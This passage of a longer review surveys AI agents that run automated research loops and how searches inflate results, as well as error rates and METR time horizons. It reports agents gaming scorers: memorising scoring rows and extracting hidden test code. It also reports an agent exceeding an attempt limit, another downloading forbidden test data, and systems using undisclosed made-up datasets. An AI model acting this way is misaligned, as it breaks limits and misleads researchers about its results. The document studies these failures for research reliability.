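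Older optimisation software can do much of the same job. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, giving each 24 hours of training time and repeating every test three times. The starting score was about 0.991. An agent that edited the code brought it down to 0.9814 with a mid-sized open model and to 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. A standard statistical optimiser called TPE, which could adjust only 14 numerical and categorical settings, reached 0.9768. The difference between the Opus and TPE scores is much smaller than the variation between repeats.

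Agents restricted to the same 14 settings did badly. One settled early on a narrow range of values and finished at 0.9904, worse than random guessing at 0.9873. Two other language-model methods ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random guessing did, although the model was given the full list of earlier failures. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimiser kept track of the trials and Claude proposed the settings for about 30% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model in early 2026, and newer models may keep better track of their trials. But for tuning only a few numbers, a classical optimiser needs little compute and is hard to beat.

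### Improving published algorithms

When a published algorithm has public code and data, new attempts to improve it can be scored against the result reported in the paper. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, used such comparisons in April 2026 for eleven algorithms from eleven fields. ChatGPT's research mode found ten of the eleven papers by looking for journal articles published after 2021 whose code normally ran within 30 seconds. Claude Code then read each paper, chose one measure and one dataset, reproduced the published result and tried to improve on it. It was to make up to 20 attempts and stop at the first that beat the published result.

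Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within a working day. A method in combinatorial optimisation ran 193 times faster, and one in bioinformatics typically ran 10.5 times faster. A new image segmentation algorithm found the best possible solution and ran more than 1,000 times faster. Some of these gains came from using a property of the problem that the original researchers had not, rather than from tuning.

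Suwannik accepted the reported results without running the code outside the agent's session, and calls them preliminary. In the network security case, the defence success rate more than doubled, but this was in a simplified simulator that the agent built because the original was proprietary. The agent tested 50 networks, while the paper had used 200. In the graph-learning case, the agent had not beaten the paper's result after 20 attempts, so it ignored the limit and went on to 38.

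Stopping at the first win also makes it more likely that a lucky score will be mistaken for an improvement, because the formula for repeated attempts applies to false successes too. If an attempt that is no better than the original has a 10% chance of scoring higher by luck, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one apparent improvement. Luck could explain a small gain in accuracy, but not a program that runs 193 times faster.

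### Tree search over programs

A keep-or-discard loop can also get stuck. Some improvements need two changes that help only together, and the loop discards the first before it can try both.

Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, avoids this by keeping every program it has tried. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe it as a tree in which each program's children are rewrites of it. At every step, ERA selects the program $u$ with the highest value of

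$$\text{rank}(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}.$$

Programs with better scores have a higher rank. $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree, $V(u)$ counts the program and all its descendants, and $N$ is the sum of those counts over the whole tree. The constant $c$, which Aygün and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search favours programs with few descendants. In a tree of 100 programs with $N = 400$, a program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.10, and one with 18 descendants gets 0.01. If ranks run from 0 to 1, that difference equals about nine places in the ranking. The search therefore spends most of its attempts on a promising line of work until it has tried it many times, and then returns to other programs.

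The model receives the selected program and its score and writes one new version, which the harness runs and adds to the tree. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

One test of ERA concerned single-cell biology. Laboratories that measure gene activity in individual cells introduce technical differences into their data, and software has to remove these without erasing real biological differences. ERA optimised its programs on one dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then scored them on six others from a public benchmark. Of the 87 methods they scored, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the top published method, partly because it applied two existing techniques in sequence, ComBat and then BBKNN. ERA first produced that combination at attempt 429. Many of the prompts summarised published methods or asked ERA to combine two of them,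 so much of what it worked with came from people's ideas.

The other main test was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official combination of forecasts from many expert teams. Each week ERA chose its model using only the preceding six weeks of data, but the test was retrospective. In a separate comparison covering only three weeks, 14 of ERA's strategies beat the official combination.

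Aygün and colleagues also checked whether the tree itself helps. They compared tree searches of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five language models on two tasks. The tree search did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Three of the ten differences, including the one that favored independent attempts, were no larger than the usual variation between repeats. Search can add little when a model already does a task very well on its first try.

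### AlphaEvolve and evolutionary search

Evolutionary search maintains a population of programs and uses a scorer to select which ones survive. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind in May 2025. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and a scorer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system then draws earlier programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, then adds only the correct programs with top scores to the database.

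If the database held only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with near-copies. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows two techniques from older evolutionary computing. It can let populations develop separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", in which the evolving programs are themselves search procedures. A call to a language model takes a lot of compute, but once the model has written a good search procedure, that procedure can test a huge number of mathematical objects with little compute.

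In the original AlphaEvolve white paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company had deployed algorithms from the system in critical parts of its infrastructure by May 2026.

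A high final score does not show how the search reached it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, with 100 rounds of changes per run. The winning program typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the work went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same branch.

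The most common change was tuning numbers, although new outside libraries and new program structures were more likely to improve the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took mathematical programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numbers with an ordinary optimiser, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run. On problems like these, a researcher could stop the evolutionary search early and finish with a cheaper method.

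### Co-Scientist and tournaments between hypotheses

ERA and AlphaEvolve need a program that can compute a score, but no program can score a hypothesis about how bacteria exchange genes. Google's Co-Scientist uses language models to judge hypotheses instead. Its subagents generate varied hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and repeat the cycle, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

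*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks hypotheses in a tournament, giving each an Elo rating like a chess player's. A model compares two hypotheses, sometimes through a simulated debate, and the winner gains rating points while the loser drops some. A hypothesis rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their comparisons. Other agents combine and refine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. A high rating means that a hypothesis tends to win comparisons judged by a language model, which is weaker evidence than a passed test.

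Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested some of the system's suggestions in the laboratory while looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates based on the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. This is encouraging, but five drugs are very few. Randomly dividing the same five into a list of three and a list of two would put both successful drugs on the longer list 30% of the time.

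The better-known case concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that help to spread resistance move between species of bacteria. In 2024, before the group had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The top one matched the group's own answer, that the DNA acquires tails from viruses that infect bacteria, which let it enter new hosts.

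Part of that answer was already public. In 2023 Penadés's group published a paper whose title states that this family of DNA elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature" (bacteriophages are the viruses in question). *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the material given to Co-Scientist included the paper. The unpublished part was that the elements can use tails from viruses of other species, and so cross between hosts. Co-Scientist had to work out that last step, and doing so in two days is still useful. But the comparison with a decade is misleading, because the group spent much of that decade testing the idea in experiments, and Co-Scientist did none.

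### The scale reached in 2026

The largest searches of 2026 used far more computation than any of these. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies this, so it is disputed how much of the idea came from the search.

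A smaller search produced an important result in cryptography. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reports that a Claude model working with one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day.

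In both cases the output could be checked. A computer verified the Navier–Stokes proof, and cryptographers can follow an attack step by step and try it on smaller keys. Thousands of failed attempts do no harm when a reliable check can reject them. A search of the same size for the causes of a disease would produce thousands of plausible explanations, and each would still need an experiment.

### The luckiest of many scores

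Most empirical research scores attempts with a number computed from limited data. That number depends partly on luck, so a search for the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only because of random noise. The best score will still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If each candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and is tested on its own 100 questions, the standard deviation is about 4.6 percentage points, so the winner will score about 81%. On new questions, it will score about 70%. A researcher who tries several defensible analyses and reports only the most striking result makes the same kind of selection by hand.

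The problem grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. The expected maximum is 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 3.9 for 10,000. Adding test data helps much more than reducing the number of candidates, because it shrinks the noise.

Searching is still worthwhile when the candidates really differ. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true quality and $e$ that of the noise. On average, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

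$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

When the two are equal, half of the lead is real. The winner is a good choice, but its score exaggerates how good.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores were exaggerated in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 items that the loop had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final results than keeping whatever scored higher. The loop was finding the improvements available, but its accuracy should be reported from items it had not used.

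### Asking the same data many questions

The 100 candidates above all existed before anyone looked at a score. In an agent's loop, each new candidate depends on earlier scores, and this can make the errors much larger.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, treat the problem as one of asking questions of a dataset, where each question asks for the average of some quantity. If an analyst fixes $k$ questions in advance and has $n$ data points, the largest error grows roughly as

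$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}.$$

If each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones, and the analyst simply takes averages from the data, the error can grow as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, these are about 0.02 and 0.10 with 10,000 data points and 100 questions, and about 0.03 and 0.32 with the same number of data points and 1,000 questions.

In an invented example, a researcher has records of 1,000 patients, half of whom recovered, and 100 yes-or-no variables generated by coin flips. The researcher decides in advance to check how each variable correlates with recovery. All the true correlations are zero, but the strongest correlation in the data will be about 0.09 by chance.

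Now the researcher uses the answers to build one more question. Each variable has a slight positive or negative correlation with recovery in this sample, about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ in size on average. The researcher flips the sign of the negatively correlated variables and adds all the variables up. The small accidental correlations now reinforce one another, and the total correlates with recovery at about $0.8\sqrt{k/n}$, or 0.25. Among new patients the correlation would be zero. A single question that depended on earlier answers nearly tripled the error.

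An agent that reads 100 scores and then combines the features that seemed to work does something similar. This doesn't require any intent to exploit the sample, since combining what worked is also a sensible way to do research.

### Held-out data, and how it wears out

The usual remedy is to set some data aside before the search begins and use them only to test the final result. The search never used these held-out data, so their noise cannot have influenced which candidate was chosen.

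In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted the autoresearch loop to find better ways of combining 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit one script but not the scorer, and it logged every attempt. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, then scored each search's winner on it once. The table gives the size of the forecast errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts.

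| Search | Data used in the search | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% smaller | 5.5% smaller |
| 2 | 49% smaller | 19% smaller |
| 3 | 19% smaller | 9% larger |

Search 3 looked better than search 1 on the search data but worse on the held-out data, where its rule did worse than no rule. All three gains shrank, as expected after selecting the best of 200 or more attempts. The two gains that remained positive are still uncertain, because 36 quarters are too few to rule out chance. Shin also warns that a language model may have been trained on text about the years after 2016, in which case the later data were not entirely new to it.

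Held-out data is fully reliable only once. If Shin had responded to the third result by changing the instructions and testing a fourth rule on the same nine years, those years would have become part of the search. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions, as evidence that this happens. Contestants submit many models and see a score for each, and Kaggle then evaluates the best entries on data it has never used before. The final scores often show that contestants had fitted their models to the first test set.

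*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) avoids repeated testing on held-out data by freezing its selections when the search ends and testing them once. That is the safest approach, but a long project may need feedback before the end, and new data can be expensive. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding random noise to each answer allows held-out data to be reliably reused for more questions. The amount of data needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, instead of in proportion to it.

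Another option is to give the agent less feedback. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, built a system that tells the agent only whether a change was accepted, not its score, and requires stronger evidence to accept changes as the search goes on. They tested it on a standard classification task, with 200 rounds per search and a test set of 2,000 examples. A loop that kept the best-scoring candidate in each round accepted 13 changes per search, and nearly 20% of those were not real improvements. The stricter system accepted about three, all of them real. Yet both ended up about 7 percentage points above the starting accuracy. The false improvements did little harm to the final result here, but they would matter to a researcher who wanted to know which changes had worked.

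Agents also seem to overfit less than the worst case allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets. Telling the agents only whether each model beat the previous best did not hurt their results. They then compressed each agent's successful strategy into a 32-token prompt and gave it to a new agent without access to the test data. The new agent largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular sample, so most of the gains must have come from ordinary good choices, such as a suitable model size.

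The result depends on what the researcher asks for. When Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a new agent worked from the short description. Some agents exploit the scoring data without being pushed to maximise the score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents received identical instructions for a task on recordings of Quran recitation. One avoided changes that would not generalise, even when this lowered its score. The other memorised the rows on which it was being scored. It did so consistently across runs and scored higher than the first agent.

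## How errors enter and survive a long run

A search can exaggerate a result even when its code is correct. Long runs also contain ordinary mistakes, and each extra step is another chance to make one.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If nothing repairs its mistakes, the probability that the whole run is free of error is

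$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the agent catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the probability that a 100-step run ends with no errors left rises to $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. With the same rate of repair, a 1,000-step run brings the probability back down to 37%.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that any one of them ruins the result, but both assumptions often fail. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its projects and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, perhaps because it misunderstands how those datasets are organised. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 57% of its runs now have no errors to repair. Many errors, such as a misspelt label on a plot, are also harmless, so a run can contain several and still reach the right answer.

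The 90% figure also doesn't distinguish between errors that crash the script and silent errors, which produce plausible output and no error message. Agents repair crashes most reliably. If the nine in ten errors that the agent fixes are the ones that crash the script, all the remaining errors are silent. About one finished run in ten then contains a mistake, and its report looks like those from the correct runs.

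### An invented example: twenty missing wages

In another invented example, a firm has 2,000 workers, half of whom took a training course. Both groups earn 3,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of 800, so training has no effect. But the wages of 20 trained workers are missing, and the payroll system recorded each of them as 9999. An agent that takes these codes for wages calculates the average for trained workers as

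$$\frac{980 \times 3000 + 20 \times 9999}{1000} \approx 3140$$

and reports that training raises wages by about 140.

The code runs, the file has 2,000 rows and no worker appears twice, so a row-count test would pass. A significance test would not catch the error either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47 to 232, and the p-value is about 0.003, but these figures account for chance in which workers were sampled, not for a wrong entry in the file.

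Further analysis can make the error worse. Suppose all 20 workers belong to one office, which has 100 trained workers. The agent breaks the result down by office and finds a gain of 1,400 there and no gain elsewhere. A language model can easily supply a reason, such as a better teacher. The report now contains a more detailed false finding, and the agent's notes record it as a fact for the next session.

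The same coding problem would not change the result if 20 untrained workers had missing wages too, because both averages would rise by 140 and the difference would still be zero. In either case, printing the highest wage would expose the problem, since 9999 is nearly nine standard deviations above the average.

### Kinds of error

Mishandled data is one of seven common types of error. The table shows how each could appear in a study of training and wages.

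| Type of error | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Wrong data handling | The agent treats the code 9999 as a wage |
| Method unsuited to the question | The agent compares volunteers with everyone else and calls the gap the effect of training |
| Data leakage | A program that predicts wages uses the test workers' wages during development |
| Invented or misremembered result | The report gives a figure for part-time workers that no script computed |
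| Citation that does not support the claim | A cited paper is about training but has no results on wages |
| Gaming of the scorer | The agent raises its score by copying answers from the scoring program |
| Conclusion stronger than the analysis | The report recommends the course to a whole country after studying one firm |

The types of error overlap. For example, a citation problem can also produce an overstated conclusion. They are still worth separating because different evidence exposes them. A list of the highest and lowest values would reveal the 9999s but not that the trained workers were volunteers.

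### Data, methods and invented results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for errors in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a successor to the 2024 system. Both are open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the models could not have memorised published answers. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides its label. For example, a string might be labelled "accept" only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from labelled examples.

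In some runs, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 30% of the labels in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 70%. Agent Laboratory once reported 71%. Its code used only a subset of the data, but the finished paper did not mention this. The gain in accuracy was small, but a reader of the paper would misunderstand what the system had tested.

In another run, Agent Laboratory generated its own dataset, according to the logs to speed up training or prototyping, and again did not disclose this in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or made-up datasets in five runs, although its instructions included a script for loading the full data, and its papers sometimes omitted this. These cases come close to inventing a result, because real code produced the number but not from the data that the paper led readers to expect.

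A separate experiment tested how the systems choose datasets. Each had to pick four from a list of 20, which ranged from easy to very hard. The datasets had random names, and the systems received the best existing score on each. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets, which made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when it did not receive the existing scores.

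Neither pattern is a sound way to choose a test. Taking the first four at least gives a random mix if the list is in random order, as it was here, but preferring easy datasets makes a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately reported whichever performance measure made their results look best. However, the systems sometimes used a different measure from the one in the instructions, so the result wasn't quite what the researcher had asked for.

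### Leakage and gaming

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the method under test. The flipped labels were meant to reveal this. A program that had learned from the test labels could have scored well above 70%, and Luo and colleagues found none that had.

Luo and colleagues did find leakage at a later stage, when the systems decide which of their experiments to write up. They took five experiments ranked from best to worst on every measure and reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the selection step did not use test scores, its choices would have stayed the same. Instead, both systems systematically favoured experiments with high test scores, even when their other results were weak.

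Here the software itself selects lucky scores, which inflates results as it does in a large search. A stronger model would still receive the test scores unless the developers changed the selection step. Leakage was more direct in DiscoveryAgent, where the agent downloaded the reserved test data against instructions.

An agent games a scorer when it raises the score without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, found many cases of this when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same simple harness.

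METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that it was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

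The problem appeared in more than one model. According to Metavert, an earlier METR review of tasks that take people more than eight hours found that at least 16% of the runs passed by the automatic scorer were illegitimate. A researcher who lets an agent work overnight towards a target score can therefore expect some of its successes to be illegitimate too.

### Citations and conclusions

Language models without access to a search engine sometimes invent references. Lotz and Wenzel report that this becomes rarer when a system searches, but that it may still cite a real paper on the right topic that doesn't support the specific claim. In the research they cite, this error affected roughly a quarter to a half of the citations from models with web search. Checking that a paper exists is quick and easy to automate, but finding this error requires reading the relevant part of the paper.

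Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested Kosmos, a system developed by the company Edison Scientific that ties each statement in its reports to a paper or a piece of analysis code. Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad objective and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or read papers, stores summaries of their results in a shared, structured record, and uses the record to plan the next cycle. An average run involves 166 data analysis tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

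To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement through their own analysis or a literature search, without seeing the code or paper Kosmos had cited for it. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

| Source of the statement | Accurate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
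| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Published literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages. They imply 21 inaccurate statements, an average of seven per report. The 57.9% figure is based on only 19 synthesis statements, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 36% to 77%. Some of the disagreements may not be mistakes by Kosmos, since competent analysts can reach different results from the same data. The pattern is still worrying, because the synthesis is what most readers would take away from a report.

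In one Kosmos run, accurate calculations led to an overstated conclusion. The dataset came from a then-unpublished study of why cooling protects mouse brains from injury. The study measured the levels of many small molecules in the brains of 17 mice. Kosmos, like the original researchers, found that the largest changes were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 molecules matched theirs, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical.

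Cells can recycle nucleotides from used parts or make them from scratch. Kosmos found no strong correlation between nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, and concluded that the cells were recycling. But the data gave only the level of each molecule at one moment, and researchers would need measurements over time to tell how active each process was. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion was not definitive.

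The amount of output makes such errors harder to find. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a Kosmos run does the equivalent of 4.1 months of expert work. They count 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, which comes to about 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis on average. Research groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that they would have needed 6.1 months to reach the same findings. Neither estimate subtracts the time needed to find the fifth of the statements that are wrong.

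Reading only the finished paper does little to reveal its flaws. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-written research contained the flaws they had studied. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The paper may contain no trace of a discarded experiment or a shortened dataset.

### Benchmarks and real work

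The systems in the Kosmos and Luo studies date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Some standard tests of research skills no longer separate the best models. CORE-Bench, a Princeton University benchmark, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. Its creators declared it solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 working in Claude Code reached 95%.

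The automatic scorer had initially given that run 78% because it marked some correct answers as wrong. Scorer errors can hide success as well as failure. A model's score also depends on the software around it, and the same model scored only 42% in the benchmark's own harness. CORE-Bench covers only part of the work. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published numbers, but those numbers may still come from a column full of 9999s.

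The same has happened with mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, and describes the tier as saturated.

AI models still have much room to improve on tests based on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the jobs of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

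*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), so an average success rate can be a poor guide to any one kind of work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

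METR has begun to test judgement as well. In one task, models design an evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff score the design. Staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while all the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

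### How long a task can be

METR's measurements of task length make it possible to compare what a model can sometimes do with what it can do reliably. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. METR then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

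$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which $p(t) = 0.8$. Both are measures of difficulty, and the agent itself usually needs much less time than a person.

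The first two columns of figures below are METR's estimates for models released up to April 2026, as Metavert lists them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
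| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take a person a long working day, but it reached 80% only on tasks that take a person little more than an hour. Many researchers would want better odds than 80% before leaving a result unchecked. If the curve relating its success rate to task length held up to 99%, Opus 4.6 would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. This estimate only illustrates how sharply task length falls as the required success rate rises. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort it.

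These ratios are also larger than a constant risk of error would produce. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The actual ratios range from 4 to 10, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always failed.

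The estimates are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that its tasks were becoming too easy, which makes the results more sensitive to how it analyses them. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model had lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped this assumption. A systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the rate at which the horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

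Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon also do not always mean equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours.

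In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If the 50% horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) is still 4 to 10 times the 80% horizon, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. METR has observed similar trends in both horizons, so models are becoming reliable on longer tasks, but the gap between the two does not seem to be closing.

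All of these figures come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on agents' performance in daily work at OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80% horizon in this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

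Those ratios rely on estimates, because METR had not tested the models and Naam had to infer their horizons from a general index of capability. Critics have also suggested that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, which would make any agent look less reliable. The ratios may therefore be too high, but a gap would probably remain even if the true ratios were several times smaller. An empirical research project also has more in common with daily work at a company than with a self-contained test.

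### What better models can fix

Stronger models make fewer errors in execution. They reproduce published results that earlier models could not, and they complete longer programming tasks. Invented references have also become less of a problem, although much of this improvement comes from access to search.

Gaming has changed less steadily. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than its weaker predecessors. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one test by the model's developer, and that test doesn't measure how often Astra would exploit a badly designed scorer in a research project.

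Other errors cannot be fixed without information the agent lacks. A better agent is more likely to notice 20 wages of exactly 9999 and ask about them. But if the payroll system had coded missing wages as 3500, the values would look ordinary, and only the documentation or somebody at the firm could reveal the problem. In the study of volunteers, the agent could list reasons why people who sign up for training might earn more anyway, but it could not recover the wages they would have earned without the course.

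The mouse study had a similar limit. Its data could not distinguish recycled nucleotides from new ones, and a more careful system would have said so. Somebody would have to go back to the laboratory and measure the molecules over time to find out which process was responsible.

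## Why sound analyses of the same data disagree

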